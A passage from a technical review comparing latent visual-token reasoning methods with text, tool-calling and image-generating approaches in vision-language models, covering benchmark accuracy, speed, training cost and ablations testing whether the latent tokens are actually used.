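Li, Chen and colleagues found that latent tokens barely affected the answers of existing models, so they tested whether text could serve the same purpose without them. Their method, CapImagine, takes the solutions in Monet's training data and replaces each helper image with a text description.

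The description depends on the kind of helper image. If the image zooms in on a region, Qwen3-VL-4B receives the question and the region and writes a short caption of what matters there. If the image has marks or extra lines drawn on it, the model receives the versions with and without them and describes what they reveal, such as a highlighted number in a table. Another pass edits the text so that the descriptions fit smoothly into the surrounding reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then learns to write the whole solution from the original image, so at test time it must describe in words what the helper image would have shown.

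At first this helped only a little. Li, Chen and colleagues blamed the data, because many of Monet's questions were too vague to answer, and some of the supposedly correct answers contradicted the new descriptions. They used a model to remove the flawed examples, which left 17,000 of the original 125,000.

The CapImagine paper reports leads over Monet of 4.0 points on HRBench8K and 4.9 on MME-RealWorld-Lite in its introduction, but 2.7 and 7.9 in its results table. The MME-RealWorld-Lite lead also depends on the paper's own run of Monet. CapImagine would be slightly behind the 55.5% that Lu and colleagues quote for Monet on that benchmark.

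Their control experiments are more informative than the headline result. In two of them, a single placeholder token, with no description and no latent vectors, takes the place of each helper image:

| Training | V* | HRBench4K | HRBench8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Monet, all examples | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 46.9% |
| Monet, 17,000 examples | 79.6% | 70.7% | 67.9% | – |
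| Placeholder, all examples | 82.7% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Placeholder, 17,000 examples | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| CapImagine, 17,000 examples | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 54.8% |

With all the examples, the placeholder did about as well as Monet, although Monet also had reinforcement learning. With the filtered examples, it beat Monet on all three benchmarks that Li, Chen and colleagues report for both. Monet's latent vectors did not improve accuracy on these tests any more than an empty marker in the same place did.

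The descriptions improve accuracy less than the headline result suggests. Using them instead of the placeholder on the same 17,000 examples gave six more correct answers on V*, about one more point on both HRBench8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite, and no gain on HRBench4K. Filtering had a much larger effect on MME-RealWorld-Lite, raising the placeholder model's score by 7.4 points.

Words helped more on the tasks that seem to call for imagery. CapImagine scored 64.7% on BLINK's jigsaws, compared with 59.3% for the placeholder model, and 49.6% on its viewpoint questions, compared with 42.9%. These scores count against the claim that such problems are hard to describe in words. But DeepLatent scored higher still, at 68.0% and 59.4%, after training on a larger dataset that included jigsaws, so these results don't show that words are the better medium.

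The comparison may also somewhat favor CapImagine. Li, Chen and colleagues used its best-performing checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. If they chose it by its benchmark scores, those scores will be a little too high. And 17,000 examples may be too few for Monet's three stages of supervised training. Neither point explains why the placeholder did as well as Monet when both were trained on all the examples.

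### Tool calls without the picture

Monet's helper images are mostly crops. A model could need a crop's visual content even if latent tokens are a poor way to supply it. Shao and colleagues tested whether models that use visible images need that content. Such a model normally requests a crop by writing a tool call with the region's coordinates and a description of what it is looking for. In their method, TextCall, the model writes the same call but, instead of the crop, receives a short note that the image was skipped.

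Earlier experiments had withheld crops from models trained to expect them, which could hurt performance merely because the input was unfamiliar. Shao and colleagues withheld the crops during training as well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 solutions with tool calls, once with the crops and once without:

| Model | V* | HRBench4K | HRBench8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
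| With crops | 78.5% | 69.3% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| TextCall | 78.0% | 73.1% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 73.9% |

TextCall answered one fewer question correctly on V* but scored three to four points higher on HRBench. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which already specifies where to look and what to find.

The HRBench result is surprising because a zoomed-in crop can give the model information it did not have. An 8K image contains around 33 million pixels, and systems often shrink large images to limit the number of visual embeddings. In ReaLVR's reinforcement learning, for example, the limit was equivalent to about 2 million pixels. A crop from the original file can restore detail lost in shrinking, while a latent token can draw only on the shrunken image. If crops don't help even here, there is little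 to gain on these benchmarks from imitating them with latent tokens.

But the bottom row weakens that conclusion, because the untrained model, answering directly without tools, had a higher average than either trained version. So the experiment shows only that crops were unnecessary in a set-up where learning to call tools lowered the average score. A model that used its crops well might lose more accuracy without them. DeepEyes V2, a tool-using model of the same size with more extensive training, scored 83.3% on V*, 76.0% on HRBench4K and 70.8% on HRBench8K in tests by Shao and colleagues.

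Reinforcement learning did not provide a cleaner test, because the model that received crops had stopped calling the tool by step 300, leaving no tool-using model to compare with TextCall. TextCall kept calling the tool and overtook the untrained model on V* and HRBench. But on CV-Bench-3D, which tests spatial relations in 3D, it scored 57%, compared with 85% for the untrained model.

Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current benchmarks. The frozen lake task is a useful counterexample, because a fine-tuned model solved almost every problem when given the map with the red arrow.

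### How the 7B models compare with stronger systems

Among 7-billion-parameter models, the best latent methods have caught up with tools on some benchmarks. These are the scores that Lu and colleagues list:

| Model | V* | HRBench4K | HRBench8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes (tools) | 85.6% | 75.1% | 72.6% | 53.2% |
| Thyme (tools) | 82.2% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| Monet | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 55.5% |
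| DeepLatent | 84.8% | 77.3% | 74.0% | 53.7% |

DeepLatent's success is partly due to Thyme, a model that uses tools. Thyme generated many of the worked solutions in DeepLatent's training data, and the questions for DeepLatent's reinforcement learning came from Thyme's dataset. DeepEyes may also be more accurate than its score in the table, since Li, Chen and colleagues report that it scores 90.0% on V*.

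Several of these papers also report results for GPT-4o, which averages 58.5% on the four benchmarks, five points below the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Beating GPT-4o means little now, because OpenAI released it in 2024 and has replaced it several times since.

ReaLVR's 7-billion-parameter model still scores well below Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger and newer model, even when the latter uses no latent tokens. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 80.0% on MMVP and 73.5% on BLINK, while the ReaLVR model scored 72.0% and 55.8%. These gaps of 8 and 18 points are much larger than the roughly two points that ReaLVR training added on each benchmark.

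## How much time and computation do they save?

In published measurements, models that use latent visual tokens finish an answer about 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast as models that call image tools or draw pictures. But they take 2% to 21% longer than the same base model does without any visual step.

### Where the time goes

A rough formula separates the costs of one answer:

$$T \approx T_{\text{input}} + (N_{\text{words}} + N_{\text{latent}})\,t_{\text{step}} + n\,(T_{\text{make}} + T_{\text{encode}} + T_{\text{read}}).$$

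$T_{\text{input}}$ is the time the model needs to encode the original image and read the question. $t_{\text{step}}$ is the time for one pass through the language model, which produces one word or one latent token. $n$ is the number of visible intermediate images. For each one, a tool or an image generator makes the picture, the vision encoder turns it into embeddings, and the language model reads those embeddings.

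With latent tokens, $n$ is zero but the model takes $N_{\text{latent}}$ extra steps. A tool-using model takes no latent steps, but it usually writes more words because the tool call is text and may include a whole program. For a model that draws its own pictures, $T_{\text{make}}$ is the largest term. Some of these models generate an image piece by piece, much as they generate words, and others refine a noisy picture over many rounds.

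A longer sequence also takes up more GPU memory, because a transformer stores vectors called keys and values for every position, which later positions need for attention. These extra vectors also slow each later step a little.

### Eight tokens or 1,296

Suppose a tool gives a model a closer view of part of an image by returning a square crop 1,008 pixels wide. If each square of 28 by 28 pixels becomes one embedding, the crop adds 36 × 36 = 1,296 embeddings. A latent block might have eight vectors, or 162 times fewer.

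The time saved is much smaller than that. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each position. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and read about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory. These figures give the following estimates:

| | Crop | Eight latent tokens, one at a time | Eight latent tokens together |
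|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1,296 | 8 | 8 |
| Operations | 20 trillion | 0.12 trillion | 0.12 trillion |
| Stored keys and values | 74 MB | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |
| Minimum time | 63 ms | 61 ms | 8 ms |

The GPU reads all 1,296 embeddings of the crop in a single pass, so the time this takes depends mainly on how fast it can calculate. In the latent loop, it must finish each vector before starting the next. Each step needs little calculation, but the GPU still has to fetch all 7.6 billion parameters from memory, which takes about 7.6 milliseconds. Eight steps therefore take about as long as reading the whole crop.

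Real systems are slower than these minimums, and running the tool and the vision encoder for the crop takes additional time. The estimates still show why the savings depend so much on whether a model produces its latent tokens together. These estimates are for a single query. A busy server can fetch the parameters once and use them for many users' queries, so the number of operations matters more and latent tokens have a larger advantage.

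### Complete answers

*Scaffolding Minds* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison. Its times are averages over 100 queries, run one at a time on a single A100. The table includes DiffThinker, which generates images, and VaLR, another latent method. The last column shows accuracy on frozen lakes from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 squares, most of them much larger than those in Mirage's tests.

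| Method | Time, frozen lake | Time, visual benchmarks | Accuracy, frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 260 ms | 740 ms | 52.0% after ordinary fine-tuning |
| Mirage | 266 ms (+2.3%) | – | 57.3% |
| LVR | 267 ms (+2.7%) | 794 ms (+7.3%) | 55.5% |
| VaLR | 268 ms (+3.1%) | 802 ms (+8.4%) | 65.5% |
| Monet | 276 ms (+6.2%) | – | 62.0% |
| Scaffolding Minds | 272 ms (+4.6%) | 784 ms (+5.9%) | 75.0% |
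| DeepEyes (tools) | about 540 ms (+108%) | 1,358 ms (+84%) | – |
| Thyme (tools) | about 680 ms (+162%) | 1,305 ms (+76%) | – |
| DiffThinker (images) | about 910 ms (+250%) | – | 64.3% |
| MVoT (images) | about 980 ms (+277%) | – | – |

On the visual benchmarks, the three latent methods are 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as the two tool-using models. On the lake task, Scaffolding Minds takes less than a third of DiffThinker's time and is more accurate.

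Some of the smallest overheads are hard to explain. By the estimate above, Mirage's four sequential tokens should add at least 30 milliseconds on an A100, but the table shows 6. Monet's eight should add at least 61, but the table shows 16. Perhaps these models wrote fewer words than the base model, or Kang and colleagues' versions produced the tokens in one pass. Neither explanation can be checked because the timings don't include word counts. The 12 milliseconds for Scaffolding Minds are more plausible because it computes all four of its tokens in one pass.

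Scaffolding Minds also differs from the other latent methods in how it chooses its targets. Kang and colleagues train a separate encoder to compress the helper image into four vectors, adjusting it to improve the language model's answers while that model stays frozen. They then train the language model to predict these vectors without the helper image, and discard the encoder afterward. During reinforcement learning, the method adds random noise to the vectors so that different attempts at a question use different latent tokens. VLPO and MVH lack this exploration. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning with this noise added 3.0 points on the lake, compared with 0.9 for VLPO.

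The accuracy comparison may be slightly unfair to the older methods. Kang and colleagues trained the other latent methods with the same helper images as their own, heatmaps showing the value of each square. In a separate test, targets from a frozen encoder worked better with red-arrow maps, scoring 61.0% compared with 57.8% for heatmaps.

### The same steps with real tools

*ProLaViT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares latent tokens with tools more directly. Its method goes through four visual steps, with four latent tokens for each. For an object search, a program makes four helper images: the image with a grid over it, the image with a box around the object, a crop, and the object separated from its background. The model's own vision encoder computes the target vectors from these images. An extra loss penalises the model if the vectors for different steps become too similar, especially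 for steps that are far apart.

For the comparison, they trained the same base model on the same steps but let it run the real image operations:

| Method | Time | Computation | V* | BLINK jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76.4% | 59.3% |
| Real tools | 3.40 | 2.17 | 79.6% | 74.0% |
| ProLaViT | 1.21 | 1.12 | 80.1% | 76.0% |

ProLaViT is 2.8 times as fast as the version with tools and about as accurate, leading by only one question on V*. The tools more than triple the time but only about double the computation, because running a tool and writing words one at a time both take time without fully using the GPU.

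Tool use is slow in this set-up because the model has to encode a new image at every step. A system that needed only one crop would lose less time. ProLaViT's overhead of 21% is well above the 2% to 8% in Kang and colleagues' table. ProLaViT uses 16 latent tokens, while most methods in that table use four or eight, and the amount of text may differ too.

### A single visual step

The largest speed-ups in this field refer to one visual step and leave out the rest of the answer. Lu and colleagues timed such steps over 200 examples, running all the models on the same hardware:

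| Model | Visual step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLatent | 83 latent tokens on average, all at once | 86 ms |
| Monet | 6.5 latent tokens on average, one at a time | 227 ms |
| Thyme | One tool call | 2,375 ms |
| DeepEyes | One tool call | 3,324 ms |

A visual step in DeepLatent is about 28 times as fast as one in Thyme and 39 times as fast as one in DeepEyes. The speedup for a complete answer is much smaller. If reading the question and writing the text took two seconds in both systems, an answer with one visual step would take about 2.1 seconds in DeepLatent and 4.4 in Thyme, making DeepLatent about twice as fast.

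DeepLatent is also faster than Monet, despite producing nearly 13 times as many latent tokens, because it builds the grid in parallel. Monet takes 35 milliseconds per token, far more than the 2 milliseconds that Kang and colleagues' figures imply. Its time is also well above the minimum for an A100, as one would expect from ordinary software.

The tool timings also differ between studies. One DeepEyes tool call took 3.3 seconds in Lu and colleagues' test, but a complete DeepEyes answer took less than 1.4 seconds in Kang and colleagues'. Cropping an image takes very little time, so the difference probably comes from the software around the tool, the size of the images and the length of the text. A speed-up over tools therefore depends partly on how well the researchers set up the tools.

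### Words can be just as fast

A latent token and a word each require one pass through the language model, so latent tokens save time over a written description only if there are fewer of them. CapImagine describes the helper image in words and was more accurate than Monet. On V*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that CapImagine decoded complete answers about as fast as Monet and nearly twice as fast as DeepEyes. This suggests that latent tokens don't always save time over words. Monet also writes sentences around its latent blocks, so its answers are not necessarily short.

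The measurements cover only decoding, so they leave out the time for reading the original image. Depending on how the crops were counted, they may also leave out some of the time DeepEyes' tools take. These omissions affect the comparison with DeepEyes more than the one with Monet, because neither Monet nor CapImagine processes new images.

TextCall, which replaces the returned crop with a short note, also saves time without latent tokens. Shao and colleagues report that it cuts the time per question by 29% to 46% compared with returning the crop. If the amount of text stays the same, running the tool and processing the crop account for up to about half the total time. To save more time than TextCall, a latent method would have to shorten the text as well as replace the crop.

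*ATLAS* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the tool call. It takes solutions that contain image-editing code and replaces each operation with one of five new vocabulary entries, which stand for drawing a line, an arrow or a shape, adding text, and enhancing the image. When the model writes the entry for a line, no program runs and no line appears, but the model continues reasoning as though it had drawn one. Because the entries are discrete, they are not latent visual tokens, and GRPO can train them like any other word.

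On BLINK's jigsaws, Guo, Liu and colleagues compared ATLAS with V-Thinker, a model that writes code to edit images:

| | V-Thinker | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 490, including 350 of code | 100 |
| Time per answer | 18.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Peak memory | 2.55 GB | 1.43 GB |
| Accuracy | 42.0% | 57.7% |

Dividing time by tokens gives about 38 milliseconds per token for both models. ATLAS is five times as fast because it writes a fifth as much, and running V-Thinker's code seems to add almost nothing. The 38 milliseconds are also close to what Lu and colleagues measured for one of Monet's latent tokens, which again suggests that a latent token takes about as long as a word. (The memory figures cannot include the models' parameters, which alone need over 15 GB at 16-bit precision.)

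V-Thinker is easy to beat on speed because most of its output is code. Guo, Liu and colleagues did not time any latent methods. Their accuracy figures also need caution, because they report 0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL on BLINK's viewpoint questions, while Li, Chen and colleagues measured 42.9%. The evaluation by Guo, Liu and colleagues probably failed to recognise many of that model's answers.

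### What training costs

Latent methods move some of the work from answering to training. Developers have to make or collect helper images, and most methods need several training stages. DeepLatent took many of its training solutions from Thyme, then went through two stages of supervised training and one of reinforcement learning on eight A800 GPUs. CapImagine needed a separate model to write its descriptions, but only one stage of ordinary fine-tuning.

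Li, Wang and colleagues report that ProLaViT took about 28 GPU-hours to train on two H20 GPUs, compared with more than 120 for methods that generate images. However, they trained only small sets of added parameters and left the language model's parameters frozen. That choice may have reduced the computation as much as the latent tokens did.

Guo, Liu and colleagues argue that latent methods are slow to train because each vector depends on earlier ones, which prevents the GPU from processing a whole example in parallel. With teacher forcing, Kang and colleagues' model can predict all the latent blocks in a solution at once. Training took 3.2 times as long when the model had to build on its own earlier blocks instead. Teacher forcing avoided this slowdown with no obvious harm, since accuracy on four benchmarks differed by at most 0.4 points between the two methods.

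Reinforcement learning can take more computation than all the training before it. On the lake task, Scaffolding Minds used about 7 A100 GPU-hours for supervised training, which brought accuracy to 72%, and another 24 for reinforcement learning, which added three percentage points. The version for the visual benchmarks took about 200 GPU-hours, and its supervised stage used 162,000 solutions with ready-made helper images.

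Those 200 hours are 720,000 seconds of GPU time. On the visual benchmarks, Scaffolding Minds is 0.57 seconds faster per question than DeepEyes, so it would have to answer about 1.25 million questions to save as much GPU time as its training used. The true number is lower, because DeepEyes needed training too. Compared with direct answers from the base model, the training saves no time, because every answer takes longer.

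## Do models use the hidden tokens when they answer?

Replacing a model's latent visual tokens with random numbers usually changes its accuracy by less than three percentage points. Four studies from 2026 replaced or damaged the tokens in a total of eight latent methods, and all four conclude that answers depend very little on what the tokens contain. Some models fail badly when the latent block is missing or malformed, but these failures rarely have much to do with visual content.

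### What a replacement can show

Suppose Mirage solves 77% of the frozen-lake puzzles with its own latent tokens. A researcher then lets it run up to the start marker, replaces the four vectors it would have computed with random numbers, and lets it write the moves. If it still solves 77%, it did not need the content of its own vectors. It may still have used that content in the original run, because a model could take a detail from a latent token when the token contains it and from the image otherwise.

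A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the inserted vectors may be unlike anything in the model's training and may cause it to repeat itself or stop before answering. One replacement that leaves accuracy unchanged is therefore better evidence than several that lower it, provided that it removes the information in the hidden tokens.

Replacing the content also leaves most of the added computation in place. Even if a latent position starts as a vector of zeros, attention can still bring in information from the image and the question as the position passes through the layers. LIVR's tokens get all their visual content this way. To remove the computation as well, researchers have to put the end marker right after the start marker, which leaves no latent positions.

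### How much do the tokens differ between images?

A latent token can carry information about an image only if it varies with the image. Li, Chen and colleagues collected tokens from Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and from Mirage on spatial planning problems. Tokens at the same position were highly similar across questions, even across different kinds of task. Ordinary image embeddings and the hidden states of written words varied much more. The tokens also grew more alike within each block. LVR's were nearly repeating by the second step and Monet's by the fifth, while Mirage's varied little throughout.

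Viveiros and colleagues measured how similar the latent tokens were across different held-out questions from Visual CoT. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for ILVR, 0.85 for LVR, 0.91 for Monet and about 0.98 for LanteRn. The target (oracle) latents varied far more for LVR and ILVR, with similarities of 0.22 and 0.33, but Monet's were almost identical, at 0.96.

Vectors can be highly similar and still carry useful content. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the second component fully distinguishes them. Viveiros and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. For each of 300 questions, they ranked all the oracle latents by their similarity to the tokens the model had generated. The correct match came first for 3.3% of questions with LVR and for at most 2% with the other models, compared with 0.3% by chance. LVR's tokens therefore contain a faint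 trace of the right image, with about ten correct matches where guessing would give one.

### Replacing the contents

The frozen lake is a good place to test content, because a model given the red-arrow map solves almost every problem. If Mirage's tokens contained the route, destroying them should cost it many maps. Li, Chen and colleagues tried four replacements, on a version of Mirage that had completed only the first training stage and on one that had completed both:

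| Latent tokens | Stage one | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage's own | 64.2% | 77.0% |
| The same fixed vector every time | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Its own, with noise added | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Noise only | 64.5% | 76.2% |
| A constant close to zero | 65.0% | 35.5% |

Replacing the hidden tokens with pure noise lowered the fully trained model's score by 0.8 points, or about three maps in 400. Replacing them with the near-zero constant lowered it by 41.5 points, but Li, Chen and colleagues report that this made the model repeat itself. The noise had the same mean and spread as the real tokens, so it was less likely to cause that kind of failure.

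Researchers replaced all of Monet's latent tokens with a single vector, the same one for every question. Monet then answered one more V* question correctly than before, but lost 1.0 point on HRBench4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

Viveiros and colleagues tested more models, including their own LanteRn, by changing the latent tokens in four ways. They replaced the tokens with zeros, random noise, or the vectors that the training procedure would compute from part of an unrelated image, or they skipped the latent positions entirely. The vectors from an unrelated image are the most natural replacement because they have the form the model learned in training but represent the wrong content. On V* and BLINK, every model stayed within two points of its original accuracy under at least one of the four changes.

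That criterion is fairly easy to meet. Chance alone moves scores by a few points on V* and on the 265 BLINK questions, and four replacements give four opportunities to land close to the original. Their results on 3,000 held-out Visual CoT questions are stronger evidence:

| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, SFT | LanteRn, RL | Monet, SFT | Monet, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 78% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
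| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 78% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 41% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 79% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| Oracle latents | 63% | 77% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 86% |

(SFT marks the versions with supervised fine-tuning only, and RL those with reinforcement learning as well.)

LVR scored five points higher without latent tokens than with its own. On BLINK, its accuracy rose from 68% to 76% when zeros replaced the tokens. So the tokens do affect LVR's answers to these questions, but they make them less accurate.

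The bottom row tests another explanation, that models would use good hidden tokens but generate bad ones. Oracle latents raised accuracy by at most four points, and LVR did just as well with no hidden tokens. Most oracle latents encode crops of the input image, so they added little new information.

Viveiros and colleagues also checked each question individually across three benchmarks. A model's own tokens did not do significantly better than all four replacements in any of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. This test can miss small effects because the tokens have to beat every replacement, not just the average one.

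They found much the same on GQA, whose questions about photographs need several steps of reasoning. ILVR scored 83.9% under every condition, but it had produced latent tokens for only 1.1% of the questions, so there was almost nothing to replace. The other models produced them for at least 97%. On BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles, Monet was the only method that did better with its own tokens than with any replacement. But its best score, 36.3%, was below the 38.5% from always choosing the most common option.

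### When a replacement breaks the model

The largest exception in the table is Monet's supervised version, whose accuracy fell from 76% to 41% when its hidden tokens were replaced with zeros. It also lost ten points on BLINK, though it gained two on V*. On GQA, its accuracy fell from 70% to between 33% and 42% whether the tokens were replaced with noise, replaced with zeros or skipped.

Swapping in vectors from an unrelated image, however, changed Monet's score by no more than about a point on three of these four benchmarks and raised it by two points on V*. Monet's target vectors are all very similar, so a target from the wrong image still contains what they have in common. The model may need this common component to continue normally, but because the component hardly changes between images, it cannot convey what is in a particular picture.

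Monet's reinforcement-learning version often stopped without giving a final answer when its latent block was altered or missing, so Viveiros and colleagues added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it continue. Without that prompt, its scores would have fallen because of a formatting failure.

Skipping the hidden tokens cut ILVR's accuracy on V* from 63% to 46%, but filling the same positions with zeros gave 65%. The model therefore needed something in those positions, or at least the usual layout, but not the vectors it generated. Skipping the tokens on Visual CoT cut accuracy by only two points, so this need also depends on the questions.

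Attention is not a reliable sign of use either. In the three models Viveiros and colleagues measured, between 0.2% and 1.8% of the attention from the answer words went to the hidden tokens. Replacing those tokens with zeros increased that share in all three models, sixfold in LanteRn.

### Contents, markers and format

Guo and colleagues separately test a latent block's contents (the vectors themselves), its boundary markers, and its format (the block's presence, position and length). MVH is a favourable test case for whether any current method stores a usable picture, because its visual targets are broad and its tokens vary more than most. Their average similarity across questions is 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet.

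They tested two versions each of MVH, ILVR and Monet on V*, HRBench4K, HRBench8K and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The numbers below are average losses in percentage points. The last column follows by subtraction from other figures in the paper:

| Version | Contents replaced | Markers set to zero | Whole block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, SFT | 1.3 | 58.5 | 8.8 |
| MVH, RL | 1.2 | 37.8 | −0.2 |
| ILVR, stage one | 0.3 | 65.1 | 12.9 |
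| ILVR, stage two | 0.6 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Monet, SFT | 2.7 | −0.2 | 5.7 |
| Monet, RL | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Replacing the hidden tokens' contents with zeros, noise or fixed vectors lowered average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. That is small compared with a score of about 67%, but as large as many of the gains developers report for them. Both versions of Monet lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, so the effect is probably real.

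Even a real loss could come from the disturbance caused by wrong token contents, rather than from losing useful information. The reinforcement-learning version of Monet lost 2.4 points when its tokens had the wrong contents but only 0.8 when it had no latent block, so the wrong contents seem to have hurt it more than the right ones helped. The supervised version lost more when the block was missing, so this comparison doesn't settle the question for that version.

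MVH's reinforcement-learning version, the most accurate of the six, did just as well without latent tokens as with them.

The markers had far larger effects. When Guo and colleagues set the markers' input vectors to zero and changed nothing else, MVH's supervised version and ILVR's first-stage version in nearly all V* runs produced one latent block after another without finishing. Mirage behaved similarly after its first training stage, and its average accuracy fell from 65.8% to 3.2%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the drop reflects a failure to answer. The markers evidently control when these models enter and leave latent mode, but this result provides little evidence about whether they help with seeing.

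The models learned this role for particular markers. On 57 V* questions, MVH's supervised version scored 79% with its usual markers and nothing between them. When two unused special tokens replaced those markers, it scored about 2%. Adding latent positions between the replacement tokens restored much of the accuracy, so the positions can also help the model answer correctly.

### What the markers recover

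Guo and colleagues then looked at the questions that a model answered correctly with its latent block and incorrectly without one. They removed the block's contents but kept its markers, and measured the share of these questions that the model still answered correctly. This share was between 78% and 100% on every benchmark for both versions of MVH and ILVR. With the benchmarks combined, it was 90% for LVR and 87% for fully trained Mirage.

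Monet depended more on the content between the markers. With its supervised version, the markers alone recovered 87% to 90% of the questions on three benchmarks but 45% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. After reinforcement learning, they recovered about 60% on the two HRBench sets. The other two benchmarks had only two such questions each.

Guo and colleagues conclude that markers and format account for much of the benefit of latent tokens. But their baseline is a model that learned to write a latent block and was then prevented from writing it. Without the block, MVH's supervised version scores about 59%, below both ordinary fine-tuning (65.8%) and the untrained model (63.5%). Most of the questions that the markers "recover" may therefore be ones the model got wrong because the block was removed. The result is good evidence that this model doesn't need the block's contents, but it doesn't explain why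 latent training beats ordinary fine-tuning.

### Can the tokens stand in for the image?

If latent tokens work like a mental picture, a model should be able to answer from them when the image is missing. Guo and colleagues tested this with the supervised version of MVH on 58 V* questions for which it had produced valid latent tokens. They recorded the tokens while the model had the image, then blanked the image and supplied the recorded tokens.

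Accuracy was 0.845 with the image, 0.228 with a blank image and no latent tokens, and 0.276 with a blank image and the recorded tokens. The share of the missing accuracy that the tokens restored is

$$\frac{0.276-0.228}{0.845-0.228} = \frac{0.048}{0.617} \approx 7.8\%.$$

This amounts to 16 correct answers instead of 13, though the condition without tokens had one fewer question, and an accuracy of 0.276 is close to chance. The 95% interval runs from −15% to 29%, so the tokens may restore none of the missing accuracy or more than a quarter of it. Guo and colleagues treat the test only as supporting evidence, but the result makes it unlikely that the tokens can replace most of the image.

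Li, Chen and colleagues ran a related test on Monet. They recorded its latent tokens for V* questions and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same objects, each about a different attribute. With the image, Monet answered 77% of them correctly. With only the latent tokens, it did worse than a model that guessed from the question text.

This is evidence against the tokens holding a general-purpose picture of the object, which should show its shape as well as its colour. It is weaker evidence against a narrower kind of memory. If the original question was about the colour of a bag, a useful token might record only "red", which wouldn't help answer a new question about the bag's shape. Monet also never learned to answer without an image, so it might fail to use whatever the tokens contain.

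In a third experiment, Guo and colleagues recorded the hidden tokens from one question, inserted them while the model answered another, and counted how often the model gave the first question's answer. It did so in 5% to 13% of cases, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

A model that ignores the inserted states should match the donor's answer about 11% of the time, not 25%. It would keep giving its own answer, which is correct 67% of the time and so different from the donor's, and its errors would match the donor's answer a third of the time if they were spread evenly over the other three options. The results are therefore about what one would expect if the swap did nothing. They cannot show much more than that, because a state can carry visual content without carrying an option letter. For example, a state that represents "red" would not lead the model to choose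 option B in a question about position.

In the V* swaps, the number of correct answers changed by at most two out of 57 for MVH and ILVR, three for Monet's supervised version, and five for its reinforcement-learning version. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but the results fit the other signs that Monet is more sensitive to its tokens than MVH or ILVR.

### Damaging words and vectors equally

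Low sensitivity to latent tokens would mean less if models were equally insensitive to their written reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues tested sensitivity to written reasoning with CapImagine, their model that describes the helper image in words. They had another model rewrite its descriptions to support a wrong conclusion, and V* accuracy fell from 86% to 23%. The words clearly influence the answer, but the comparison with Monet is unfair because the altered text supported a wrong answer, while Monet's replacement vectors contained no information.

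In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of damaging the latent blocks and the written reasoning. They recorded 100 complete responses from each of four models: Mirage, Monet, CoVT and SkiLa, which generates latent "sketches" between pieces of text. They removed the latent blocks, replaced them with blocks from another response, or shuffled their order. They did the same to the written reasoning and measured how each change affected the probability that the model gave to its original answer. In most conditions, damaging the text lowered that probability much more than damaging the latent blocks.

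For Mirage, they plotted the logarithm of the probability after the damage against its value before, with one point per response, and fitted a straight line. No effect at all would give a slope of 1. They interpret a lower slope as greater dependence on the damaged part:

| Damage | Latent blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Swapped with another response | 0.94 | 0.92 |
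| Shuffled | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The swap shows little difference between the two, and it is the most natural kind of damage because it uses real blocks and real sentences in their normal places. Removing and shuffling produce larger differences, but Luo and colleagues could test these on only 39 of the 100 responses because the others had fewer than two latent blocks.

The slope can also miss damage. If a swap lowered every log-probability by 2, each answer would become about seven times less likely, but the slope would still be 1. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this in a later experiment, where the fitted line accounted for most of a uniform fall. The average probabilities are a better guide, and they do fall further for text in most conditions.

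When the researchers removed the written reasoning from Mirage, SkiLa and CoVT, they kept the closing sentences, which often state the answer. Monet writes only one latent block, so there was no text between blocks to remove, and they deleted all its text instead. This makes Monet's greater sensitivity to text less surprising. Its answers depended to some extent on both the text and the hidden tokens.

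Keeping the rest of the response fixed can also hide a latent token's effect. Suppose a latent token helps a model notice a hole on the lake, and the model then writes "there is a hole below the player". Removing the token afterwards leaves that sentence in place, so the answer hardly changes even though the token was useful.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained in the same way as Mirage. They altered its first latent block and had it regenerate everything after that. Between 15% and 17% of its final answers changed, but its accuracy did not fall below the original 52%. The block therefore affects some answers, but its original contents were no better for accuracy, on average, than the altered ones.

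### Why the developers' ablations look different

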